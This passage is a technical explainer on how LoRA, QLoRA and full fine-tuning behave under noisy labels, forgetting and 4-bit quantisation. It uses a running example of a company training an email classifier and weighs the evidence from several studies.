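Training length probably explains most of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues trained BERT for 20 epochs, while the April 2026 study trained GPT-2 for three. In experiments by Tänzer and colleagues, BERT learned no new examples in the third and fourth epochs and did most of its memorising later. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, three epochs gave it little time to memorise scattered wrong labels with either method, so LoRA had little memorisation to prevent.

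The GPT-2 control should then be compared with BERT's peak accuracy instead of its late accuracy. Across the twelve BERT settings, peak accuracy ranged from 2.4 points higher with full fine-tuning to 3.7 points higher with LoRA. LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 1.6 points in GPT-2, which is within that range, so the two studies are compatible.

It also matters which labels are flipped. In the GPT-2 control, full fine-tuning scored 75.5% when the researchers flipped the labels of the examples they estimated to have the most influence on the model, and 82.3% when they flipped the same share at random. A wrong label on an influential example can mislead the model while it is still learning the general pattern, before it starts memorising. A method that only slows memorising would not help much against that.

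The effect of a given noise rate depends on the number of classes. At 60% symmetric noise on BANKING77, a query has a 40% chance of keeping its correct label and only a 0.8% chance of getting any particular wrong one, so the correct label is still by far the most common. At 40% asymmetric noise, 60% of the labels are correct, but all the mislabeled queries in a class get the same wrong label. Full fine-tuning peaked at 78.2% with the symmetric noise and only 66.9% with the asymmetric noise, although fewer labels were wrong. Reviews that are either positive or negative have only one possible wrong label, so flipping 40% of them resembles the asymmetric case. The same would be true of the company's "complaint" and "other" labels.

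The results for Llama 3.1 only partly fit this explanation. With 40% symmetric noise, LoRA scored 90.2% on TREC, which has six classes, and 64.6% on SST-2, which has two. But LoRA still scored 87.4% on TREC with 40% asymmetric noise, so a single rival label cannot be the whole reason for the poor result on SST-2.

Model size probably explains little of the gap between the two comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and GPT-2 about 124 million, and a BERT three times as large as BERT-base showed the same pattern. BERT picks a class through a new output layer, while GPT-2 writes the label as a word. Training GPT-2 for 20 epochs on randomly flipped labels, with several seeds for each method, would show whether this difference matters.

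### Stopping before the model memorises

LoRA and full fine-tuning reach similar accuracy on the noisy task if training stops near the peak. An adapter helps more when training runs too long. On BANKING77 with 60% symmetric noise, accuracy fell by 19.7 points between its peak and the last epochs with full fine-tuning, and by 4.4 points with LoRA. Stopping early also limits forgetting in many cases with either method.

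Noisy labels can be enough to find the peak. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fully fine-tuned BERT on noisy labels. They stopped when accuracy peaked on a validation set (examples held back from training) that was as noisy as the training data. On news articles with 70% of the labels replaced at random, accuracy on a correctly labelled test fell by only about 10%. Four methods designed to handle noise raised the peak by less than 4% at best.

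A noisy validation set works because random errors lower every model's score without changing the order. If a model's true accuracy is a, the noise rate is ε and there are K classes, its expected score on labels with symmetric noise is

a × (1 − ε) + (1 − a) × ε/(K − 1)

With four classes and 40% noise, a model whose true accuracy is 90% scores 55% against the noisy labels, and one whose true accuracy is 70% scores 46%. With two classes, the same models score 58% and 54%. That gap is only 4 points, and a validation set of 1,000 emails has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. For a two-class task with many wrong labels, the company would need a larger validation set to decide when to stop training.

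The calculation fails if the errors follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues also used news headlines in Hausa, labelled by rules such as matching words against a list of African countries and capitals for the topic "Africa". About half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35%, far more than with 70% random errors. BERT's losses on right and wrong labels overlapped much more, which suggests that it learned both at similar speeds.

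If the company's keyword rule also labelled the validation emails, they would contain the same mistakes as the training emails. A model that had learned to call every message with the word "refund" a complaint would score higher on them than one that had not, and early stopping would select it. The company could avoid this by labelling a few hundred validation emails by hand, without correcting the other 50,000.

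## The argument that low rank limits memorising wrong labels

In the BERT experiments, LoRA lost less accuracy than full fine-tuning when training ran too long, which the researchers attributed to the adapter's small capacity. In February 2026, Steele developed this idea into a theory with three results: a low-rank adapter cannot fit every possible set of labels, the best rank falls as the noise rate rises, and the model learns correct patterns before wrong labels. The first result holds for small enough adapters, but an ordinary adapter on a large model has far more capacity than it needs to memorise a set of wrong labels.

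### How many labels a low-rank change can fit

LoRA changes a d × k matrix by adding BA, and the two thin matrices contain r(d + k) numbers at rank r. Some of these are redundant. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product the same, as does inserting any invertible r × r matrix M, because (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA. M has r² entries, so

degrees of freedom = r(d + k) − r² = r(d + k − r)

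Steele argues that each training label puts at least one independent condition on the change. If there are more examples than degrees of freedom, the adapter cannot fit every possible labelling. In a real dataset most labels follow a pattern, which takes little capacity to learn, so Steele compares the degrees of freedom with the number of wrong labels.

Steele's main language test used DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, and AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles in four topics. With 30% of the labels wrong, 36,000 articles are mislabelled. One 768 × 768 matrix at rank 4 has 4 × (768 + 768 − 4) = 6,128 degrees of freedom, far fewer than 36,000. But Steele's adapters changed two matrices in each of the six layers:

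| Adapter on the query and value matrices | Matrices | Degrees of freedom in one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, rank 4 | 12 | 6,128 | 73,536 |
| DistilBERT, rank 16 | 12 | 24,320 | 291,840 |
| Llama 2 7B, rank 16 | 64 | 130,816 | 8.4 million |

The total for rank 4 is twice the number of wrong labels. Steele's theorem covers only one matrix, so it does not prove that the total over all twelve is valid, but the matrices can change independently during training.

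For the company with 50,000 emails, a rank-16 update to just one Llama 2 matrix has more than twice as many degrees of freedom as there are emails. QLoRA doesn't change this, because storing the frozen weights in 4 bits leaves A and B the same size. So the bound gives no reason to expect an ordinary QLoRA run to resist wrong labels. This is consistent with Llama 3.1's poor result when 40% of its film-review labels were flipped.

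The bound still supports a weaker claim, that a limit exists and rises with rank. A rank-1 adapter on one Llama 2 matrix has 8,191 degrees of freedom, fewer than the 15,000 wrong labels the company would have at 30% noise. This limit is approximate, as Steele acknowledges, because fitting a label only requires the labelled class to score highest, not an exact output. An adapter may therefore fit more labels than it has degrees of freedom.

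There is also a proof in the other direction. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, assumed that fine-tuning changes a model so little that its outputs respond linearly to the weights. They showed that LoRA can then reach the same training loss as full fine-tuning if

r(r + 1)/2 > number of examples × number of outputs

They also showed that, after a tiny perturbation of the loss, training can't get stuck in a worse solution. At rank 16 the left side is 136, so under these assumptions LoRA can fit the wrong labels as well as full fine-tuning can on a yes-or-no task with one output and up to 135 examples, and low rank gives no protection. For 50,000 emails the guarantee requires rank 316, but lower ranks may be enough in practice.

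### Capacity measured in bits

Degrees of freedom are an indirect measure of memory. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured memory directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits each, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helped to predict another. If the trained model could encode a sequence in 500 bits, the adapter must have stored 204 bits about it. They trained on larger and larger sets and took the highest total number of bits stored as the adapter's capacity.

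On a small model, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and these figures were still rising when training stopped. An adapter's smaller capacity therefore comes mostly from its having fewer parameters.

The same unit works for wrong labels. With noise rate ε and K classes, recording which labels are wrong, and what each wrong one is, takes

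bits per example = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

For AG News at 30% noise, this is 1.36 bits per article, or 163,000 bits in total. The rank-4 DistilBERT adapter has 73,728 parameters, so at 2 bits each it can hold about 147,000 bits, which is slightly too few.

This estimate fits Steele's capacity experiment better than the degrees of freedom do. Steele trained adapters of rank 2 to 64 on AG News for 50 epochs. With correct labels, every rank reached over 99% accuracy on the training data. At the higher noise rates, ranks 2 and 4 stayed below 100%, while ranks 32 and 64 could approach 100% even with 40% of the labels wrong.

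| Noise rate | Wrong labels | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24,000 | 125,000 |
| 40% | 48,000 | 193,000 |
| 60% | 72,000 | 231,000 |

A rank-4 adapter has 73,536 degrees of freedom, which is more than the number of wrong labels in every row, so a lack of degrees of freedom can't explain why it fell short. But its capacity of 147,000 bits is too small at 40% and 60% noise. A rank-32 adapter can hold about 1.2 million bits, which is enough for every row.

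The agreement is only rough, because the figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from other models. Steele's low learning rate of 0.00002, the same as Pandey's, could also have limited the memorising by slowing training. *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, warns that people often forget to raise the learning rate when they switch to LoRA.

By this estimate, adapters for larger models almost certainly have room to memorise all the labels. Each of the company's 50,000 emails has one of two labels, so the labels carry at most 50,000 bits. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and could hold 80 million bits, 1,600 times as much. Even a rank-1 adapter could hold about 100 times as many bits as the labels carry.

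How much an adapter can store also depends on which layers it is applied to. With the same number of parameters, adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers in the small model, and more than four times as much in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Steele's language experiments and the earlier BERT experiments adapted only attention matrices, whereas QLoRA users usually adapt both kinds of layer. An ordinary QLoRA adapter may therefore memorise more wrong labels than those experiments suggest.

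*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that memorisation rises with rank and levels off at a fixed rank. It found that lower ranks can be more efficient per parameter, but Tan and colleagues found the opposite, so exactly how capacity changes with rank probably depends on the material.

An adapter with room for wrong labels will not necessarily memorise them. Tan and colleagues also trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. After three epochs, it had stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems, because it could learn most of what it needed as a general skill.

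In another task, they planted secret codes that the model could not work out from the question. The adapter stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared four times in the training data, which the model saw twelve times over three epochs. It stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once. A randomly flipped label resembles these codes because the model cannot work it out from the email. The adapter memorises such material through repetition, which is another reason to avoid unnecessary epochs.

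### Does more noise call for a lower rank?

Steele's second result balances two kinds of error. If the rank is too low, the adapter misses part of the real pattern. If it is too high, the adapter fits accidents of the training sample, including wrong labels. For n examples, Steele writes the expected error, apart from constants, as

r^(−2a) + rd/n + εrd/n

The first term is the missed pattern, the second is ordinary sampling error, and the third is the effect of wrong labels. The constant a describes how quickly the pattern becomes easy to capture as the rank rises, and Steele expects it to lie between 1 and 2. The rank with the lowest total error is proportional to

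[n/(d(1 + ε))]^(1/(2a + 1))

More noise lowers the best rank slightly. With a = 1, raising the noise rate from 0 to 40% multiplies the best rank by 1.4^(−1/3) = 0.89, a fall of about 11%, so a best rank of 8 would become 7. With a = 2, the fall is only 6.5%.

The effect is small partly because Steele's derivation assumes that the second and third terms have the same constant. If wrong labels did ten times as much damage as this assumes, the same change in noise would lower the best rank by 42%. Steele also derived the formula for squared error and treats it as only a qualitative guide for classification.

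Steele tried ranks 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on AG News with 30% noise and found the best accuracy at about 8. Because the noise rate stayed the same, this does not test whether noise lowers the best rank. Repeating the search at other noise rates would not settle it either, because the ranks tested are too far apart to detect a fall from 8 to 7. The formula is therefore weak support for choosing a lower rank when labels are noisy.

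### Correct labels first

The third result concerns the order of learning. Correctly labelled sports articles push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. Random wrong labels push in scattered directions and partly cancel. In Steele's simplified model of training, the shared directions therefore grow first, and memorising begins around the time

t* ∝ ln(1/ε)/(γσ_r)

where γ is the learning rate and σ_r is the strength of the weakest correct pattern that a rank-r adapter can learn. Raising the noise rate from 20% to 40% makes t* 43% earlier.

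The formula implies that higher-rank adapters memorise later, but Steele concludes that they memorise earlier. Steele orders the patterns from strongest to weakest, so a higher rank includes weaker patterns, which makes σ_r smaller and t* later. The experiments support Steele's conclusion rather than the formula. With a rank-8 adapter on AG News at 30% noise, the loss on correctly labelled articles fell first and the loss on mislabelled ones fell later, and larger ranks shortened the delay.

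Fully fine-tuned BERT learns in the same order, so this order is no reason to prefer LoRA. Tänzer and colleagues attribute BERT's resistance to wrong labels mainly to pretraining. A randomly initialised model with the same architecture had no long middle phase in which it ignored them.

The order is not universal either. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports models that fitted wrongly labelled arithmetic examples faster than correct ones.

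A more serious exception for the company is that models may memorise real mistakes without delay. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) collected labels from experts, crowd workers, automatic rules and GPT-3.5 for the names in 5,885 news sentences. They fully fine-tuned a large relative of BERT on each set of labels for 100 epochs. With simulated errors, the model's predictions at first matched the correct labels more often than the noisy ones it was training on, but with real errors they matched the noisy labels more often from the start.

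Early stopping therefore helped little. With labels from rules and similar automatic sources, about 40% of which were wrong, the model scored 65.9 out of 100 after ten epochs. Using the correctly labelled test set to choose the best epoch raised the score only to 67.0, while training on just the sentences without errors raised it to 81.1. For labels like those from the company's keyword rule, finding the mistakes is likely to matter much more than choosing when to stop.

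### Finding wrong labels with two adapters

Steele proposes to find mistakes by comparing two ranks. The method trains a rank-4 and a rank-16 adapter on the same noisy data for ten epochs, then calculates for each example

rank discrepancy = loss with the high rank − loss with the low rank

Both adapters should fit a correct label, so the value should be near zero. If only the high-rank adapter has memorised a wrong label, the value is strongly negative, and the method flags the example.

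On AG News at 30% noise, 91.1% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the method found 91.1% of the wrong labels. F1, which combines these two figures, was therefore also 91.1%. It was 79.6% on IMDB film reviews and 64.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The image networks classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, so their predictions were probably too inaccurate to identify wrong labels reliably.

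The method seems to depend on knowing the noise rate. F1 on AG News was lower at both 20% and 40% noise, as one would expect if the method flagged about 30% of the examples every time:

| Noise rate | Measured F1 (%) | Highest possible F1 when flagging 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| 30% | 91.1 | 100 |
| 40% | 82.2 | 85.7 |

Steele suggests using an estimated noise rate or a set of examples with known labels to set the threshold. The company could get both by checking a few hundred emails by hand.

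The detection results don't confirm Steele's capacity explanation, which requires the number of wrong labels to lie between the capacities of the rank-4 and rank-16 adapters. There were 36,000 wrong labels. The two capacities are 6,128 and 24,320 for one matrix, both too low, and 73,536 and 291,840 for all twelve, both too high. The number of wrong labels does fall between the two capacities when they are estimated in bits. But a comparison of ranks 16 and 32, which should both have had enough capacity, still reached an F1 of 78.9%, far better than the 30% expected from random flagging. The higher rank probably also memorises faster, so the two adapters differ even when both could eventually fit all the labels.

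A second adapter may not be necessary. Tänzer and colleagues built a detector from the losses of a single BERT, and it reached an F1 of 97.2% at 30% noise after four epochs of full fine-tuning. Their task was different from Steele's, so the scores are not directly comparable. Steele did not test detection with the losses of one adapter.

Better detection did not lead to better classification. Plain training scored 91.53% on AG News and 88.01% on IMDB, while Steele's method scored 91.46% and 86.47%. The plain scores come from single runs, so the small gap on AG News means little. If memorised labels had done much harm there, a method that identified most of them should have scored clearly higher.

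### The missing comparison with full fine-tuning

Steele set out to explain why LoRA resists label noise better than full fine-tuning, but did not run full fine-tuning. The experiments also used only symmetric noise, so they did not test errors that follow a pattern, such as those a keyword rule makes.

Steele cites Biderman and colleagues for the claim that LoRA is more robust. Their Llama 2 study measured learning and forgetting without deliberately wrong labels, so it cannot support a claim about label noise. The earlier BERT comparison is better evidence.

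### Why a model can resist wrong labels and still forget

The citation conflates resistance to wrong labels, which depends on how much an adapter stores about individual training examples, with forgetting, which depends on how much the adapter changes the model's answers to other inputs.

For example, a rank-1 change has the form s·uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and s is the strength. For an input x, it adds s(v·x)u to the matrix's output. The change has only d + k − 1 degrees of freedom, so it can store little about individual emails. But the capacity formula doesn't limit s, and if s is large and v is a direction that many old tasks use, this one change can disrupt all of them.

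Both mismatches occur in practice. Learning 3,000 new facts with a rank-1 adapter lowered Llama 3.1's MMLU score by almost 10 points. The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found are also only a few strong directions. In contrast, the models in *Reason to Rote* memorised false sums and still answered new sums almost perfectly.

A low learning rate or few epochs can keep the update small, so the model has less chance to memorise individual labels and its other answers change less. But the model may also learn less of the new task, and Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model which changes less will forget less. Even so, the company could not tell from good accuracy on correctly labelled complaints whether the model can still sort emails by department.

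## Forgetting with a quantised base model: Llama 3.1 at 16, 8 and 4 bits

QLoRA would let the company train a larger model on the same graphics card, because it rounds the frozen base model's weights from 16 bits to 4. In December 2025, a study of Llama 3.1 8B reported that this kind of rounding also reduced forgetting. That would be surprising, because QLoRA freezes the same weights as LoRA and trains an adapter of the same form. Any extra protection against forgetting must therefore come from the rounding.

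### What rounding changes

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Dettmers and Pagnoni chose 16 values between −1 and 1 to suit trained weights, which roughly follow a bell curve around zero. The values lie close together near zero and further apart towards the ends, so each occurs about equally often in a typical weight matrix. They call this format 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4.

QLoRA splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights. It divides every weight in a block by the size of the largest one, then replaces the result with the nearest of the 16 values. To use the weights again, it multiplies the stored values by the same number, called the block's scale. Here is an invented block of only four weights, with a scale of 0.05:

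| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Nearest NF4 value | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0310 | 0.62 | 0.5626 | 0.0281 |
| −0.0120 | −0.24 | −0.2844 | −0.0142 |
| 0.0040 | 0.08 | 0.0796 | 0.0040 |
| −0.0500 | −1.00 | −1.0000 | −0.0500 |

If all four inputs are 1, rounding changes the output from −0.027 to −0.032.

Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. If the last weight were −0.5 instead of −0.05, the second and third weights would both become zero. But a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. QLoRA therefore also rounds the scales to 8 bits, in groups of 256, which reduces the extra storage to 0.127 bits per weight. This step, called double quantisation, saves about 3 gigabytes in a 65-billion-parameter model.

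For an input x, a layer with an adapter computes

output = W̃x + (α/r)BAx

where W̃ is the rounded matrix converted back to 16-bit numbers. The conversion does not recover the digits that rounding removed. Training sends gradients through W̃ but changes only A and B, which stay in 16 bits.

The rounded matrix equals W₀ + E, where E is the rounding error. E stays fixed throughout training, so QLoRA is LoRA applied to a slightly different model. The adapter can learn to correct some of this error, which may be why QLoRA does so well on target tasks. After tuning on two instruction datasets, Dettmers and Pagnoni's Llama models averaged 53.1% on MMLU with NF4 and 53.0% with 16-bit LoRA. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports similarly close results over repeated runs of phi-1.5, with 74.7% for QLoRA and 74.8% for 16-bit LoRA.

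### Llama 3.1 trained on three kinds of task

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, trained Llama 3.1 8B at three precisions: 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit NF4. All the models used LoRA with rank 8 and the same learning rate, 0.0002, for one pass through each dataset. They learned three kinds of task in turn:

1. Language understanding, from eight sets of questions such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande.
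2. Mathematics, from GSM8K.
3. Code, from a set of programming instructions, with HumanEval as the test.

During the second and third stages, the researchers replayed between 0% and 20% of the earlier training data.

Quantisation alone made little difference when the model learned a single task. The 8-bit models scored 1% to 2% below the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit models 3% to 5% below. Larger differences appeared when the model learned the tasks in turn without replay. The 16-bit model started at 74.4% on language understanding and lost about 30 points after training on the later tasks. Guessing would average about 35% on the eight language understanding sets, so the model lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The quantised models, especially the 4-bit one, kept substantially more of their accuracy.

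Replaying just 0.1% of the earlier data raised accuracy on language understanding after the mathematics stage from 45% to 65%. For a company with 50,000 old emails, 0.1% would be 50 emails. So little data is unlikely to have retaught the model eight datasets. More likely, the model still had much of the knowledge, and the replayed examples only had to show it the tasks or the answer format again. The study did not test this, but it would fit the pseudo forgetting that earlier experiments found in Llama 2.

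With 20% replay, precision made little difference. The 4-bit model scored 79.0% on language understanding and the 16-bit model scored 77.9%. Both scores were higher than the 16-bit model's score before the later stages.

### How strong is the evidence for quantisation?

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each condition only once. On HumanEval, the 4-bit model solved about 66 problems (40%) and the 16-bit model about 33 (20%). That gap is too large to come from the choice of test problems, but it could come from an unlucky training run. In one test in *AQLoRA*, a new quantised method led QLoRA by 1.1 points with one random seed but by only 0.3 over three seeds, because QLoRA's first seed was its worst.

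The paper also describes its results inconsistently. Its title and abstract favour 8 bits as the best balance between learning and retention, but its analysis singles out the 4-bit model for retaining the most without replay. The abstract states that quantised models need less replay than 16-bit ones, yet it also recommends 5% to 10% replay for mathematics and code, and 10% to 20% for quantised models. The conclusion describes heavily quantised models as highly sensitive to the amount of replay.

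The main replay result is also hard to reconcile with the claimed advantage of quantisation. The abstract reports the same improvement, from 45% to 65%, at all three precisions. If all three models scored about 45% after mathematics without replay, quantisation had given little protection against forgetting by then, and its advantage must have appeared during the code stage.

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues suggest that rounding noise acts as regularisation, discouraging the model from fitting the new data too closely, but they did not test this. The idea comes from work such as *QReg* (2022), which studied image networks trained with quantised weights. Those weights change during training, so their rounding errors change too, and the network has to learn a solution that tolerates small disturbances. QLoRA's base weights are fixed, so their rounding errors stay the same throughout training and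 the adapter can learn to compensate for them.

A fixed error could still affect forgetting, for example by changing the gradients that reach the adapter. One way to test this would be to add random errors of the same size to the 16-bit weights, freeze the weights and train with ordinary LoRA. If that model also forgot less, the errors would be the likely cause. If not, the cause would have to be something more specific to the quantised models, or chance.

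*Encoding Invisible Causation for Bridge Diagnostic Agents* (Yasuno, 2026) gives the same explanation for a different result. Yasuno fine-tuned a Japanese version of BERT with LoRA and with QLoRA to identify the causes of damage to bridges. Both methods classified 101 of 116 test descriptions correctly, but on a more varied set of 100, QLoRA got 47 right and LoRA 34. That gap is borderline statistically significant. Yasuno did not test whether the model kept its earlier abilities, so even a real advantage would show better generalisation to new inputs, not less forgetting.

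Training on wrong labels would also test whether quantisation acts as a regulariser, since a regulariser should slow the memorising of random errors. But no known study has trained the same model with LoRA and QLoRA on the same flipped labels. The QLoRA runs on mislabelled reviews had no matching runs with a 16-bit base model.

### Separating rounding damage from forgetting

A QLoRA model can do worse than the original on an old task because rounding damaged the base model before training or because training made it forget. Separating these effects requires scoring the quantised model before fine-tuning.

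Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, measured all the scores needed for one example. They used QLoRA to teach SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to recognise handwritten digits from images written out as rows of numbers. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 43.7% at full precision, 19.9% after 4-bit rounding and 14.2% after QLoRA training at rank 16. Therefore

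total loss = rounding damage + loss during training

43.7 − 14.2 = (43.7 − 19.9) + (19.9 − 14.2)

29.5 = 23.8 + 5.7

Without the middle score, an experimenter might blame training for the whole 29.5-point drop, when only a fifth of it occurred during training. Rounding barely affected the other two tests, lowering HellaSwag from 51.7% to 50.8% and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 75.4% to 75.2%. The effect of rounding therefore has to be measured separately on each test.

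The drop in score during training may also understate forgetting. If the adapter repairs 3 points of rounding damage while causing 8 points of forgetting, the score falls by only 5. Training a 16-bit LoRA model as well would show how much the model forgets when there is no rounding damage to repair.

Retault and Berreby did not train a 16-bit LoRA model, so their results cannot show whether quantisation protected the model. If a 16-bit LoRA model had fallen from 43.7% to 35%, it would have lost 8.7 points, compared with 5.7 for the QLoRA model, but would still have solved more than twice as many problems as the QLoRA model. A company choosing between them would care more about the final accuracy than the smaller loss.

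They compared QLoRA with sparse adapters, which change a scattered selection of weights instead of making a low-rank change. One sparse-adapter model scored 45.1% on GSM8K after training, slightly above its starting point. But it had a full-precision base and trained for fewer epochs per round, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adapter type. Among the QLoRA models, the lowest rank again gave no special protection. The rank-1 model fell 8.8 points during training, to 11.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

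Some studies don't test the quantised model before training, so they can't separate the effect of quantisation from that of fine-tuning. For example, Mai (2025), in *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, used QLoRA to train Llama 3.2 1B on 2,000 Alpaca instructions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 33.5% to 3.7%, while HellaSwag stayed at about 61%. Mai describes the drop in mathematics as catastrophic forgetting, but quantisation may have caused part of it, since SmolLM2 lost more than half of its GSM8K accuracy from quantisation alone.

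Even an average over many questions can miss damage from rounding. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, told models about repeated changes to a fact, such as someone's favourite colour, and asked for the latest value. They did no fine-tuning. Over all questions, 4-bit rounding lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B only from 97.6% to 96.5%. But when the prompt gave 64 successive values for facts of this kind, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.0% at 8 bits and to 68.3% at 4 bits. For the company, a quantised model might sort ordinary emails as well as before but do worse on long threads in which a customer keeps changing an order.

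### The same quantised model, different data

When several fine-tuned models start from the same quantised base, differences between them cannot come from rounding damage to that base. Dettmers and Pagnoni provide such a comparison. They trained Llama models with QLoRA on eight instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU:

| Training data | Llama 13B, MMLU (%) | Llama 65B, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
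| None | 46.9 | 63.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 33.3 | 56.7 |
| Longform | 43.2 | 59.7 |
| Alpaca | 47.8 | 62.5 |
| FLAN v2 | 51.4 | 63.9 |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 18 points lower after training on Self-Instruct than on FLAN v2, with the same rank, learning rate and number of steps. The choice of data could therefore remove most of the model's advantage over guessing, or increase it, at the same precision.

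A language model wrote the Self-Instruct answers, so some are probably wrong. But Alpaca's answers are also machine-written, and training on them slightly raised the smaller model's score. FLAN v2 includes a wide range of academic tasks, which may have prepared the models for an exam like MMLU. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the loss to wrong answers.

The kind of ability tested also matters. In *Aletheia* (2026), ordinary LoRA lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 50.8% to 48.8%, averaged over three seeds. In the December 2025 study, the same model lost about 30 points on tasks it had recently been fine-tuned to do. The training data differed, so the gap does not prove that fine-tuned skills are more fragile. But the company should test sorting by department directly, because a stable MMLU score would not rule out a large loss there.

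### Learning rate and precision

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues used one learning rate at every precision, so they could not tell whether a lower rate would have protected the 16-bit model. A study from May 2026 suggests that this could matter far more than the number of bits. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training*, continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on web text for 10,000 steps, with and without 8-bit rounding:

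| Learning rate | 16-bit, MMLU (%) | With 8-bit rounding, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 26.66 | 26.73 |
| 0.00001 | 43.36 | 43.17 |

Lowering the rate raised the 16-bit model's score by 16.7 points. At either rate, rounding changed the score by less than 0.2 points.

Cheng and colleagues first compared the quantised models only with a 16-bit model trained at the higher rate. The quantised and 16-bit models had forgotten about equally, so quantisation appeared to be the only problem. They noticed the forgetting when they trained a second 16-bit model at the lower rate. It had not been apparent from the training loss.

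They also suggest that rounding acted as helpful regularisation at the higher learning rate, because the quantised model scored 0.07 points more. But both scores were barely above guessing, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment trained all the weights and used a different 8-bit format, so its numbers do not apply to QLoRA. Still, comparing precisions evidently requires testing several learning rates, as does comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning.

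Low precision can also make a model lose more of what it has learned. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how many bits of fact each model stored. When most weights could take only three values, a 50-million-parameter model ended with 6% of the capacity of its 16-bit counterpart. The low-precision models first learned many of the facts, then lost most of what they had stored.

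In this case, a lower learning rate was sometimes worse. A 25-million-parameter model kept its facts for 250 passes through the data at a rate of 0.0005, but all eight runs with rates held between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed within 500 passes. The failure began in the output layer, at a birth month the model could never predict. One of the three 16-bit runs at the largest size collapsed similarly, so low precision seems to make the problem more likely rather than create it. QLoRA does not train its base weights at low precision, so this failure may not affect it. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that rounding protects what a model has learned.

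### Rounding the model again after training

Rounding a model after fine-tuning can undo what the training changed. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, in which researchers train a model to forget something, such as the text of a book. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that much of the supposedly forgotten material came back when they rounded the trained model to 4 bits. With methods designed to also preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect.

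In one example of this calculation, a model trained on the Harry Potter books scored 99.8 on a test of reproducing the text. After unlearning it scored 13.0, or 13% of the original score. Quantisation lowered the original model's score to 85.3 but raised the unlearned model's to 75.6, which is 89% of 85.3. The quantised baseline matters here too, because dividing 75.6 by 99.8 would have given 76% and understated the recovery.

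The explanation is that unlearning usually changes each weight very little. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' example, the largest weight in a block is 200, and the allowed values are evenly spaced:

spacing = largest weight / 2^(number of bits − 1)

The allowed values are therefore 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 rounds to zero, so moving a weight from 3 to 4 doesn't change its rounded value, while moving it from 12 to 13 changes the rounded value from zero to 25. If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of 1 alters the rounded value of about 4% of them at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits.

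The same thing happens with NF4. In the earlier block of four weights, raising the first weight from 0.031 to 0.032 leaves its restored value at 0.0281. Raising it to 0.033 instead moves the restored value to 0.0361, four times the intended change.

Normally this does not affect QLoRA, because it rounds the base model before training and keeps the adapter separate in 16 bits, so small changes survive. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how the model converts the base weights back to the adapter's precision when it runs, then adds the adapter's correction.

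They may not survive if the company merges the adapter into the base weights and rounds the result to 4 bits again, for example to run the model on cheaper hardware. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) notes that QLoRA does not directly produce a merged, quantised model, although some other methods do. The second rounding could remove part of the new complaints skill. It could also undo some forgetting, if small weight changes caused it, while adding new rounding damage. Tests run before merging would not detect these changes.

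Merging can cause a smaller problem even without a second rounding. The adapter was trained with the rounded weights, including their rounding errors. If the company adds it to the original 16-bit weights, any part of the adapter that corrected those errors will introduce errors into the output.

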